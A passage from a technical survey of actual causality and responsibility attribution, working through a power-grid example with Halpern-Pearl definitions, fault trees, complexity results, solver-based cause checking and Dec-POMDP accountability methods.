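Chockler and Halpern's k is the number of variables that the investigator sets to values they did not have. The 2015 version doesn't allow her to set any variables outside the suspected cause that way. *HANSARD* adopts the 2015 version and concludes that the original degree no longer applies. It reports the size of the witness set as a separate measure and does not call it a degree of responsibility. Du and Chen also adopt the 2015 version, but they grade each cause by

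1/(size of cause + size of witness set)

and give each agent the highest grade of any cause it takes part in. The formula isn't their own invention, since Halpern gives the same one in his survey of the subject.

Du and Chen's formula matches the original degree on the original evening but not for A on the evening of the blocked backup, although they write that it recovers the original degree. Under the 2005 version, the investigator can also hold LB at its actual value of 0. That requires no change, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. The newer formula counts LB as a member of the witness set, which lowers A's degree to 1/2.

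| Evening | Action | Cause it belongs to | Witness set | Original degree | Newer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Missing halt | {M} | none | 1 | 1 |
| Original | A's overload | {A, B} | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original | B's overload | {A, B} | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocked backup | Missing halt | {M} | none | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked backup | A's command | {A} | {LB} | 1 | 1/2 |
| Blocked backup | B's command | none | – | 0 | 0 |

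*HANSARD* is right, then, that the old count doesn't carry over unchanged to the 2015 version, but Halpern defined a degree of responsibility for that version. *HANSARD*'s own measure, the size of the witness set, is incomplete by itself, because the set is empty both for the missing halt, which was decisive, and for A's overload on the original evening, which was not. An investigator would do best to report the size of the cause and the size of the witness set separately. A's figures are then 2 and 0 on the original evening and 1 and 1 on the evening of the blocked backup. Halpern's degree is 1/2 on both evenings, so it doesn't show this difference.

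*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which deals with machines controlled by software, grades responsibility more simply, as 1 divided by the size of the minimal necessary set. On the evening of the blocked backup, if an investigator looked only at which commands would have to change, that set would be {A, B}, and B would get 1/2 even though its command did nothing.

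Counting actions also lets an agent dilute its responsibility. Suppose A had sent ten commands, each enough to overload its line. Preventing the blackout without the monitor would then require changing all ten as well as B's command, so a simple count of actions would lower A's degree from 1/2 to 1/11. Du and Chen prevent this by merging such messages when they have the same author. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a family of grading methods with the same protection for agents that each see only part of their situation and act over many steps.

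The 2022 paper also tested how much the grades depend on the definition of a cause. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game often used to test learning agents, the 2015 version frequently violated two properties that the paper proposes for causes in such settings. Correcting for the violations could change the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the grading method. Because the paper itself proposes the two properties, these figures don't prove that the corrected grades are better. They do show that a degree of responsibility is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of a cause the investigator used.

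### Adding a variable to clear an agent

Halpern and Pearl accept that a cause is relative to a model. How much room this leaves the modeller becomes clear if someone adds one variable to the original evening. Let N = 1 if B overloads its line and A does not:

N = B and not A

Y = (A or N) and not M

The grid goes down on the same evenings as before. But N was 0, so the investigator may freeze it there. With N frozen and A set to 0, the grid stays up. Under the 2015 version, A's overload is now a cause on its own, and B's overload is not part of any cause. An expert hired by B's owner could clear B by adding N to the model.

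Halpern makes the same change to a model of a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match, and he regards the result as a feature. In his view, a modeller who adds only that variable wants to know whether the fire was due to the lightning, and the answer is yes. If the modeller instead adds three variables, one for each way the fire could have come about (lightning alone, match alone, or both), the lightning and the match both become causes.

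That reply works for a researcher who is choosing a question, but B's opponents in court wouldn't accept it. A better reply is that the variables stand for different things, even though the new equations have the same form as those for the evening of the blocked backup. LB is the state of a power line, and an engineer could keep that line from overloading even after B had sent its command. N only describes a combination of what A and B did. Nobody could hold N at 0 on an evening when B overloads its line and A doesn't, because N is then 1 by definition. A rule that each variable must be something a person could in principle set independently of the others would exclude N and keep LB, though it would not stop a modeller from leaving a variable out.

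### Switches that only reroute the inevitable

Suppose a routing agent R has to send surplus load down one of two weak lines. Whichever line gets the load will fail and take the grid down with it. Leaving out the monitor, write R = 1 if the agent picks the first line, and L1 and L2 for the failure of each line:

L1 = R

L2 = not R

Y = L1 or L2

R picks the first line. The 2015 version counts this choice as a cause of the blackout, even though it made no difference to whether there was one and most people would say it wasn't a cause. The second line did not fail, so the investigator may freeze L2 at 0. With L2 frozen, neither line would have failed if R had picked the second line.

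Lee and Bareinboim illustrate this objection with a light that has two circuits, and they show that it applies to all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. It also applies to CNESS, the counterfactual version of the NESS test. An earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens correctly excludes switches as causes, but it also excludes an agent whose action cut off a backup.

Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, where the two tracks rejoin further on. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, but it is a cause if there are separate variables for "went on the left track" and "went on the right track". Halpern addresses this by ranking situations by how normal they are. A train that fails to take the left track when the switch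 is set to the left is abnormal, so the investigator should disregard that case. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, who developed the ranking together, use "normal" to mean what is frequent, what is typical and what the rules require. Halpern treats the ranking as subjective and open to argument by lawyers.

But the same answer might also imply that A was not a cause in the blocked backup case. There, the investigator fixed LB at 0 and supposed that A held back. In that scenario, nothing blocks B's command, yet B's line still doesn't overload, which is no more normal than the train's behaviour. Anyone who rejects one of these cases as abnormal needs a reason to accept the other.

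Lee and Bareinboim change the definition instead of adding a ranking. Their investigator may give other variables any values she likes, but she may only touch variables that would stay the same if the suspected cause changed. There must also be a path from the suspected cause to the outcome on which every intermediate step is itself a cause, and the alternative to the suspected action must not pass the same test. These conditions give the expected answers in all the grid cases:

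- R's choice is not a cause. Changing it changes both L1 and L2, so the investigator can't hold either of them, and the grid goes down in any case.
- On the original evening, B's action doesn't depend on A's, so she may set B to 0. A's overload is then a cause on its own, as in the 2005 version.
- On the evening of the blocked backup, A's command is a cause. B's is not, because LB would have been 0 with or without it.

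On the last of these evenings, A's command counts as a cause only if the model includes B's command as a variable. If the modeller treats B's readiness to act as part of the background, the equation for B's line becomes LB = not LA. The equations are then the same as the routing agent's, so A's command is no longer a cause. A's owner has a reason to prefer that model. Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge the general problem. They show that if a model is too coarse to distinguish a switch from an action that cut off a backup, a definition that rejects the first must also reject the second. They conclude that the distinction has to be made in the model rather than in the definition. Their definition covers only single actions so far, and they leave joint causes for later work.

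### Causes at any distance

When a variable can take many values, it is easy to find one that would have prevented the outcome. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe a machine at position 49 that pushes a block from position 50 to 52, while an obstacle stands behind them at position 20. If the obstacle had stood directly in front of the block, the block would not have moved. The obstacle's position is therefore a but-for cause of the push under every version of the definition, and it would still be one if the obstacle were three million metres away. The researchers compare this to the philosophical puzzle of whether the Queen of England caused some flowers to wither because she could have watered them.

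Another problem with the 2005 version is that whether one actor counts as a cause can depend on what *other* actors could have done. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If the larger polluter could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause. If the larger one could also have dumped 50, the smaller one is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would have been decisive in that case. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause in either case. But the smaller one would usually count as a contributing cause in law too, and Halpern suggests that degrees of blame may work better here than a yes-or-no definition.

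Chuck and colleagues handle distant obstacles by dividing the possible situations into regions. In most situations, only the machine's position affects where the block ends up. If the actual situation lies in that region, the obstacle is not a cause. Their program learns the regions from recorded data. In simulated tasks that included pushing objects with a robot, it found the causes much more accurately than methods that relied on rules of thumb such as physical closeness. They also sketch a stricter variant, in which a fact counts as necessary only if changing it would alter the outcome in some minimum share of situations. This threshold could miss causes of rare disasters. The monitor's halt matters only on evenings with an overload, so if overloads are rare enough, the threshold would rule out the monitor's silence as a cause.

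*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) instead takes into account how far a change departs from what actually happened. The paper's ordinary degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest cause containing the variable, is the special case where distance is the number of variables changed. Measuring distance is useful when a small reduction in A's load would have saved the grid but B's load would have needed a huge one. The modeller must still decide how many megawatts on a line are equivalent to a one-second delay in the monitor, and the grades will depend on that choice.

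### Do people judge responsibility this way?

Judges and juries will have to interpret these numbers, so it matters whether the numbers are close to people's own judgments of responsibility. The evidence is mixed. Halpern reports online experiments with voting scenarios in which Chockler and Halpern's simple degree broadly predicted how people assigned responsibility in many situations. People's answers also depended on what they considered normal and on how likely the events had been beforehand. Other research he cites found that people conflate responsibility and blame, which the formal definitions separate.

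In a more recent study, *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Saxena and colleagues compared people's judgments with formal models of causation in settings where several agents act in sequence. According to *HANSARD*, they found that no formal measure consistently matched those judgments.

People may also treat an AI system and a human differently when both do the same thing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the roles of a human user and an AI system in a story about hacking. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame. However, when the party doing the hacking had a medium degree of autonomy, participants assigned more of the causality and blame to that party, whether human or AI. A structural causal model does not represent this kind of difference,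 so if A were a human operator with the same equation, its degree of responsibility would still be 1/2.

This mismatch doesn't affect an operator who wants to know what would have prevented the blackout, because people's opinions of A don't change what the grid would have done. It matters much more if a court treats a degree of 1/2 as a finding about fault. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several ways of dividing blame among agents and concluded that none is best, because the properties people want from them conflict, so someone has to choose which properties matter in a given case. For a related reason, *HANSARD* supplies only the evidence and the measures, and leaves the verdict to people.

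## How is the smallest preventing change found?

A minimal preventing set shares at least one fact with every minimal sufficient set. Suppose investigators change some facts of the evening and leave the rest alone. If the unchanged facts include a whole sufficient set, the blackout still happens. If they don't, some way of changing the other facts prevents it. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with every set on a list a hitting set of that list. The minimal preventing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

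The original evening had two minimal sufficient sets, {A, no halt} and {B, no halt}. To find the preventing sets, the investigator lists every way to pick one member from each.

| From {A, no halt} | From {B, no halt} | What changes | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | {A, B} | yes |
| A | no halt | {A, M} | no, M alone would do |
| no halt | B | {B, M} | no, M alone would do |
| no halt | no halt | {M} | yes |

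This answer agrees with the earlier table of all seven possible changes. But the lists of minimal sets quickly become very long as the number of agents grows. When seven agents overload their lines and any three overloads are enough to cause the catastrophe, there are 35 minimal sufficient sets and 21 minimal preventing sets. With twenty agents and a threshold of ten, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal preventing sets.

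An investigator who wants only one smallest preventing set can avoid writing out the lists. She starts with an empty list of sufficient sets and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the smallest set of changes that hits every sufficient set on the list.
2. Simulate those changes. If the grid stays up, stop.
3. If it goes down, the unchanged facts were sufficient. Trim them to a minimal sufficient set and add it to the list.

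On the grid, she first changes nothing, and the grid goes down. She trims the three facts to, say, {A, no halt}. She then tries changing A, which fails because {B, no halt} is still in place, so she adds that set to the list. M is now the only single change that hits both sets, and it works. Nothing smaller would have worked, because any preventing set has to hit every set on the list.

### Cut sets and path sets

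Safety engineers know both kinds of set under other names. In aerospace and nuclear energy, they draw fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure at the top down to basic failures at the bottom. A failure spreads up through an AND-gate only if all the gate's inputs fail, and through an OR-gate if at least one does. The AND-gate at the top of the grid's tree has two inputs, the missing halt and an OR-gate that joins the two overloads.

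A minimal cut set is a minimal set of basic failures that brings the system down, so the grid's minimal cut sets are its minimal sufficient sets. A minimal path set is a minimal set of components that keep the system up as long as they all work. It corresponds to a minimal preventing set. If an engineer swaps the AND-gates and OR-gates in a fault tree, the cut sets of the new tree are the path sets of the old one, so a program that finds cut sets can also find path sets.

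Engineers mostly use fault trees before an accident to see what could go wrong, but Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use them afterwards to find the causes. They turn each tree into a structural causal model and identify the causes under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. For the 2015 version, the investigator deletes every event that didn't occur, and the minimal path sets of the remaining tree are exactly the causes made up of basic events. If A alone had overloaded its line, B's overload would be deleted, leaving the path sets {A} and {no halt}, each of which would be a but-for cause.

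One example is a lock in Utrecht with an underwater camera. Members of the public ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting, and the lock's operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. If all three fail on the same day, the cut sets are {electricity} and {public, operator}, which have no member in common, so no single change would open the lock. By the theorem, the causes are {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}.

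Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, causes in a fault tree are always single events, and every member of every cut set that occurred is a cause. Which events count as causes can also depend on how the engineer draws the tree. For example, "the electricity fails, or both the public and the operator fail" is logically the same as "the electricity or the public fails, and the electricity or the operator fails." Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator doesn't. The 2001 version then counts the public's failure as a cause in the second tree but not in the first. Caltais and colleagues consider such differences desirable, because the intermediate gates represent real subsystems that someone could intervene on. The 2015 version gives the same causes for both trees.

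This is consistent with the earlier finding that a modeller can clear an agent under the 2015 version by adding one variable, N, because N's equation, "B and not A", contains a "not", and ordinary fault trees have no gate for that. For the same reason, they can't represent the blocked backup, where A's overload prevented B's. In that case, the minimal preventing sets are {M} and {A, B}, while the causes among the agents' actions are {M} and {A}. Path sets therefore reliably identify causes only where no event can prevent another.

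### What the search should minimise

On the original evening, neither {M} nor {A, B} has a removable change, so a search for a set with no removable changes may return either. A search for the fewest changes returns {M}.

A search for the set of changes that takes the least effort may return a larger set. Suppose that changing M takes 5 units of effort, perhaps because the operator would have to recertify the monitor, and changing A or B takes 1 unit each. The search would then return {A, B}, which takes only 2 units, instead of {M}. As long as every change takes some effort, no change can be removed from the returned set without losing the prevention, but the set can contain more changes than the smallest preventing set.

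The investigator may also want to find the latest moment when someone could still have prevented the blackout. Suppose the grid failed at 20:30, and the monitor needs two minutes to cut the load, while A and B need ten minutes to ease an overload. The monitor could have saved the grid until 20:28, but A and B only until 20:20. Finding this moment helps in designing an emergency stop, because an operator who can wait longer has more time to learn whether the emergency is real.

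A binary search can find that moment in a long record with few tests. If the blackout was avoidable at one step, it was avoidable at every earlier step, since the agents could have acted as they did up to that point. The investigator can therefore test the middle of the run, discard half of it and repeat, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand steps. In each round she has to find out whether *any* continuation would have averted the blackout, which can be hard. This search doesn't work for one fixed action, which might succeed at one step but fail at an earlier one. For example, a brief load cut at 19:00, before either overload began, might have achieved nothing.

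Counting changes is harder when actions build on one another. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, compare several ways to measure a sequence of actions. In their example, a robot can break a fragile object by picking it up and dropping it, but it must first chill a sturdy one to make it brittle. One measure is the number of actions. Another is the number of kinds of property the actions affect, such as whether the robot is holding something. The second measure can let in irrelevant actions, because the robot could pick up and drop some other object beforehand without affecting any new kind of property. Liu and Belle therefore also consider combining the two measures.

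Removing an early action can make later ones impossible. For example, the robot can't drop an object it never picked up. Liu and Belle remove these impossible later actions before they check whether the outcome still occurs. On the grid, A might have had to log in to a line's controller before overloading the line. Removing the log-in would then also remove the overload, so an investigator who lists the two removals as separate repairs counts the same repair twice.

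### How hard it is to check a cause

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size in the worst case. A problem belongs to the class NP if every correct "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, as with a finished jigsaw puzzle. For the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A problem belongs to the class co-NP if every correct "no" answer has such evidence.

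Under the 2015 version, given a witness set and new values for the suspected facts, one simulation can confirm that the change would have prevented the outcome. The second clause of the definition is therefore in NP. The third clause, minimality, is in co-NP, because finding a smaller set that also passes proves that the original set wasn't minimal. Checking a cause involves both clauses, and Halpern shows that it is complete for D₁ᵖ, the class of problems that require both an NP condition and a co-NP condition to hold.

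The earlier versions are harder because they require the outcome to still occur whichever combination of certain other variables the investigator restores to their actual values. Checking even one proposed setting can therefore take very long. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, prove that the 2005 version is complete for D₂ᵖ, the same kind of combination one level up in the polynomial hierarchy. They also report the older results for the 2001 version.

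| Version | Models without feedback | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general (one level above NP), NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no | NP-complete |
| 2005 | D₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| 2015 | D₁ᵖ-complete in general, NP-complete for a single fact | polynomial time |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Caltais and colleagues get this result because repairing one more component can never make a fault tree fail. So the investigator needs no witness set, and she can check that a preventing set is minimal by putting back just one failure at a time. Listing all the causes can still take exponential time.

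Worst cases may also be rare in practice. For the 2001 version, the difficulty comes from trees in which an AND-gate and an OR-gate on the same path share an input. Of 54 real-world fault trees in a standard collection, only 10 have any such path.

### Handing the question to a solver

Engineers solve many NP-complete problems every day with general-purpose programs called SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and either finds values that meet them all or proves that there are none. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) translates the 2015 definition into such conditions. To find out whether {A, B} is a cause on the evening of the blocked backup, the investigator writes:

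- Y = 0, so the grid stays up
- M = 0, as it was
- LA = A, or LA keeps its actual value of 1
- LB = (B and not LA), or LB keeps its actual value of 0
- Y = (LA or LB) and not M
- A and B may take any value

The two "or" conditions let the solver choose the witness set, so there is no need to try every possible one. To keep the grid up, both lines must be sound. LA can be 0 only if A is 0, but LB can stay at 0 even when B is 1. The solver therefore finds a solution in which only A changes, which proves that {A, B} isn't minimal.

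The 2019 method may have to list every solution to check minimality, and there can be an enormous number of them. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) instead searches for the solution that changes the fewest suspects. One of its methods uses MaxSAT, a variant of SAT in which the solver may break certain conditions but must break as few of them as possible. In the example, "A stays at 1" and "B stays at 1" are conditions it may break, while a rule it must obey requires at least one suspect to change. The solver finds a solution that breaks only the first condition, so only A changes.

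Their other method is integer programming, where every condition becomes an inequality between whole numbers. For example, "y = x₁ or x₂" becomes

0 ≤ 2y − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1

and the program minimises the number of suspects whose values change.

The same approach can minimize the total weight of the changes. Ibrahim and Pretschner give every change a weight of 1, but MaxSAT accepts other weights. If the investigator names all three facts of the original evening as suspects, the solver returns {M} when the weights are equal, and {A, B} when M has a weight of 5 and A and B have a weight of 1 each.

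The tests covered 37 models, the largest with 8,207 variables. Every method answered the questions about the smaller models in under a second, including those about a 95-variable model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. On the larger models, the 2019 method answered 187 of 224 questions and ran out of memory or exceeded two hours on the rest. Both new methods answered all 224, each within about 100 seconds. In extreme cases, the 2019 method took 113 minutes on questions that the new methods answered in less than five seconds.

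Investigators can also start with far too many suspects. In a model with 4,103 variables, the solvers narrowed up to 50 suspects to causes with 2, 5 or 11 members. MaxSAT took about two seconds and integer programming about five. But the solvers only search among the suspects, so they can't find the monitor if an investigator leaves it out.

A third method therefore works without suspects. It marks every variable as changed, frozen at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. The program first maximises the number of variables left to follow their equations, which is equivalent to finding a cause with the highest degree of responsibility. If several causes tie, it selects the one with the fewest members. It answered 63 of 67 questions about the larger models, and took 63 seconds on a model with 8,207 variables. On a more complicated model of employees stealing an encryption key, it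 took 280 seconds with 5,500 variables and 1,400 seconds with 6,600, and it ran out of memory at 7,150.

Because this method selects for high responsibility, it doesn't always return the smallest preventing set. It would return a cause with two members and three frozen variables over a single fact with five frozen variables. It also returns only one cause, so on the evening of the blocked backup it would return the missing halt, which needs no witness set, and leave A out.

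All of these methods require yes-or-no variables and an equation for each one. An investigator may be able to write such equations for power lines and locks, but nobody has them for a language model.

### Searching with only a simulator

Reyd and colleagues replace the equations with a simulator. Their program needs a list of variables and their possible values, a way to run the system with some variables changed or frozen, and a score for how close a failed change came to preventing the outcome. On the grid, the score might be the number of lines still overloaded. The investigator has to devise the score for each system, and Reyd and colleagues give no general method for doing so.

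The basic method is a beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage. In the blocked backup case, the program first tries each change on its own. Supplying the halt prevents the catastrophe, so the program records {M} and doesn't extend it. It then adds a second change, or a frozen variable, to the most promising changes that failed. Changing A with LB frozen works, so {A} is a cause. Changing both A and B also works, but the program discards {A, B} because it contains {A}.

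A wider beam, which keeps more candidates, makes the search more accurate but slower. On 300 small random models whose right answers were known from exhaustive search, a beam of 4 found exactly the right set of causes 59% of the time. A beam of 256 did so 83% of the time but needed about nine times as many simulations. Limiting the depth also causes errors. The search was right for 56% of the models when it stopped after two steps, compared with 95% when it stopped after five.

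A second method works backwards from the outcome. It looks for causes among the variables that directly affect the blackout, then among the variables that affect those, and so on. It keeps variables frozen from one stage to the next. For example, once it has found that LA is a cause with LB frozen, it keeps LB frozen while it tests A. Reyd and colleagues prove that this finds every cause if the program searches each stage exhaustively. For the encryption-key model, the method found all the causes in 0.02 seconds with two attackers, using about 500 simulations, and in 1.23 seconds with ten, using about 60,000. On small random models where every cause was a single fact, however, the plain beam search needed fewer simulations.

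Working backwards requires a correct map of what directly affects what. In tests, adding one false connection per variable to the map left every answer right but increased the number of simulations by about 77%. Removing up to one true connection per variable reduced the share of models solved from 100% to 40%, and removing up to two reduced it to 14%. An investigator who isn't sure whether one agent could read another's messages should therefore assume that it could.

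The riskiest shortcut saves simulations by freezing the remaining variables without testing the result. Some of the sets the program then returns don't prevent the outcome, which is worse for an operator than a set with one change too many.

### Undoing changes until the failure returns

Programmers have long used a simpler method, delta debugging, which needs neither a score nor a map. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed it to find which part of a long input makes a program crash. The method removes a large piece of the input and runs the program again. If the program still crashes, that piece was irrelevant. If no large piece can be removed, the method tries removing smaller ones. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt reported in 2002 that their program had reduced a sequence of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to 3 actions. This task and a second one, which reduced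 896 lines of a web page to one, took 139 test runs and 35 minutes in total.

Used this way, delta debugging finds a small sufficient set. To find a preventing set, the investigator starts with many changes that together avert the disaster, then undoes changes as long as it is still averted. On the original evening, she might begin by changing A, B and M, then split the changes into {A, B} and {M}. If she tests {A, B} first, she finds that the grid stays up and keeps that half. Neither A nor B is enough alone, so she stops with {A, B}. If she had tested {M} first, she would have stopped with {M}. The method doesn't compare {A, B} with {M}, so it doesn't guarantee the fewest changes or the lowest cost.

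The search guarantees only that no single change can be removed from the final set without the catastrophe returning. Suppose the set includes moving the monitor's clock and the grid's clock forward by an hour. Undoing either change alone puts the clocks out of step, and the halt arrives too late, but the catastrophe would still be prevented if both were undone. This can easily happen among agents that coordinate with one another, though not in an ordinary fault tree, where an extra repair never does damage. An investigator should therefore also try removing the remaining changes in pairs.

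### The best alternative with at most k different actions

When an agent makes a long series of decisions, changing an early one alters the situations it meets later. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method that accounts for this. It considers action sequences that differ from the recorded one in at most k places, and looks for the one that would have led to the best outcome.

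Trying every combination is slow. With 20 decisions, five options each and three changes, there are 72,960 alternatives, before counting those with fewer changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision. Let V(t, s, j) be the best result still achievable from situation s at step t with j changes left. Then

V(t, s, j) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + expected V(t + 1, s′, j′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and j′ is j if a is the recorded action and j − 1 if it isn't. With no changes left, only the recorded action is allowed. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, situations and permitted changes, and not with the number of combinations.

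The expectation uses the probabilities that fit what actually happened. If the agent takes the recorded action in the recorded situation, the recorded result follows, so a change can't look better because of luck in the steps it leaves untouched. To find the fewest changes that avert a disaster, an investigator can raise k, the number of changes allowed, from zero until the chance of the disaster is low enough. This requires a good estimate of how each action changes the situation, and the situation must include everything that matters for what comes next. Other programs search a tree of several agents' possible actions, or edit the traces of language-model teams and rerun them.

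### Repairs that only work once

A change that would have prevented one blackout may not prevent the next, because it may work only because of when events happened to occur. Suppose the monitor now checks the lines every ten minutes and cuts the load whenever it detects an overload, and an overload brings the grid down in four minutes. One evening, only A overloads its line, starting ten seconds after a check, and the grid goes down before the next check. If A had started thirty seconds earlier, the monitor would have detected the overload and saved the grid. Starting earlier is therefore a minimal preventing change for that evening, as an extra check would have been.

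Starting thirty seconds earlier every evening would not make the grid less likely to go down. If overloads begin at random times, a check falls within the four minutes on 40% of evenings, however A shifts its start time. In 1,000 simulated evenings, the grid would go down about 600 times with or without this repair, while checking every three minutes would catch every overload. To compare the two repairs, the investigator has to turn each changed action into a changed policy and run it on many evenings with new demand, timing and faults. Both repairs would work every time on a replay of the recorded evening, so replaying it cannot distinguish them.

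Reyd and colleagues build such repetition into their search. When a simulator includes chance, a change counts as preventing an outcome only if the outcome's estimated frequency falls below a threshold. Their program tries each change 30 times, then runs only the borderline cases further, which cut the number of simulations by up to 37% with little loss of accuracy. In their main experiment the threshold was 0.65, so a change could pass even if the key was still stolen in more than half the runs. That is far too lenient for approving a safety measure, though it may be good enough for tracing causes through a noisy model.

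A stricter threshold requires many more runs, because a rare blackout may not appear in a small number of them. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a blackout is below one in a thousand per evening, researchers must simulate about 3,000 independent evenings without one.

The more changes a search tests, the more likely it is that a useless one will appear to work by chance. Suppose a program tests 1,000 useless changes on five simulated evenings each, and every evening still has a 60% chance of a blackout. About ten of the changes will get through all five evenings without a blackout. The investigator should therefore retest any change that seems to work, using new simulated evenings.

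The most robust repair may include more changes than a minimal set. Suppose a repaired monitor still misses one overload in 20, and repaired control agents A and B each still overload their line on one evening in 50. Repairing only the monitor leaves a blackout on 5% of evenings if the agents keep overloading their lines every evening. Repairing only A and B leaves one on about 4% of evenings if the monitor stays silent. Repairing all three reduces the risk to about 0.2%, provided the failures are independent. If one faulty sensor can make all three fail, the risk will be higher, and the simulated evenings will show this only if they include that fault.

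## What changes when the agents are learned and react to one another?

Changing one agent's action changes what the other agents see, and they may respond by doing the harm themselves. Suppose that B is now a learned agent that can see A's line. In training, B earned rewards for keeping customers supplied, so it has learned to overload its own line whenever A does not. One evening A overloads its line, B sees this and holds back, the monitor stays silent and the grid goes down. The equations are

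B = not A

Y = (A or B) and not M

and the facts are A = 1, B = 0 and M = 0.

If A had held back, B would have overloaded its line and the grid would have failed anyway, so A's overload is not a but-for cause. To save the grid without the monitor, an investigator has to set A to 0 and hold B at 0. The but-for test therefore returns the pair {A, B}, even though B did not overload its line.

In the blocked backup case, the dependence between the agents came from a rule in the grid's software, which an engineer could read. Here it comes from a policy that nobody wrote, so the investigator can find out how B reacts only by watching it or by running it in situations that did not occur.

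### Agents that see only part of the situation

Researchers often model such a system as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each agent picks its own actions, and partially observable because no agent need see the whole situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions. The model runs in rounds:

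1. The system is in some state, such as the load on each line and the position of each breaker.
2. Each agent receives an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong.
3. Each agent updates its information state, which is whatever it remembers and uses to decide. For a language model, this is roughly the text in front of it.
4. Each agent's policy turns its information state into an action, possibly with some randomness.
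5. The actions, together with chance, produce the next state.

A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state, but that isn't enough to work out what would have happened on one particular evening if an agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic turn the Dec-POMDP into a structural causal model in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They give every random step its own noise variable, so that an agent's action becomes a fixed function of its information state and a noise value. An investigator who knows the noise values can change one action and rerun the rest of the evening with the same noise, with each agent applying its usual policy to what it now sees.

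### The assassin who would have tried again

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic illustrate the problem with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and whose policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons the water at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first dose, he would have poisoned the water at the second chance. The but-for test therefore identifies the cause as his poisoning the water at the first chance together with his *not* poisoning it at the second. This result is odd because it counts not poisoning the victim as part of the cause of their death by poison.

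The assassin left the water alone only because he knew it was already poisoned. If the first dose had been missing, he would have been deciding about clean water, and his actual choice is not evidence of what he would have done then. The three researchers conclude that an action can be part of a cause only if its agent's information state would have been the same in the counterfactual world. The assassin's choice to leave the water alone fails this requirement, so it moves to the witness set, and the first poisoning is a cause on its own. On the grid, B would have seen that A's line was not overloaded, so B's restraint also moves to the witness set, and A's overload is a cause on its own.

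Their full definition divides a minimal but-for set in two. Actions whose agents would have had the same information form the cause, and the rest form the witness set. The investigator may assign counterfactual values to actions in the witness set, which the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition does not allow.

The 2015 version also gets the assassin right, but it fails in a second example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or his wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If the investigator holds fixed that the wine was poisoned, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the 2015 version counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But he could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The bodyguard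 is in the same position as the routing agent that could only choose which line would fail.

Halpern's remedy for switches, ranking situations by how normal they are, doesn't help here. If it is abnormal for the poison and the antidote to be in the same drink, the ranking excludes every world in which the victim lives, and even the assassin no longer counts as a cause. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic instead require the cause and the witness set to be minimal *together*. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

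The information requirement also affects grading. Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, as adapted to this setting, an assassin who would have poisoned the water only once gets a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again gets 1/2 because the investigator must also block his second attempt. The three researchers' own grading methods give both assassins a degree of 1.

In their simulated games of Goofspiel where the two agents on the losing or drawing team took 12 actions between them, the 2015 version usually misplaced at least two of the 12, putting them in a cause when they belonged in a witness set. The but-for test usually misplaced at least three. Even their own definition rarely gives a single answer. In a five-round game that ended 0–0, 19 different combinations of cause, alternative actions and witness set satisfied it, each of which would have turned the draw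 into a win.

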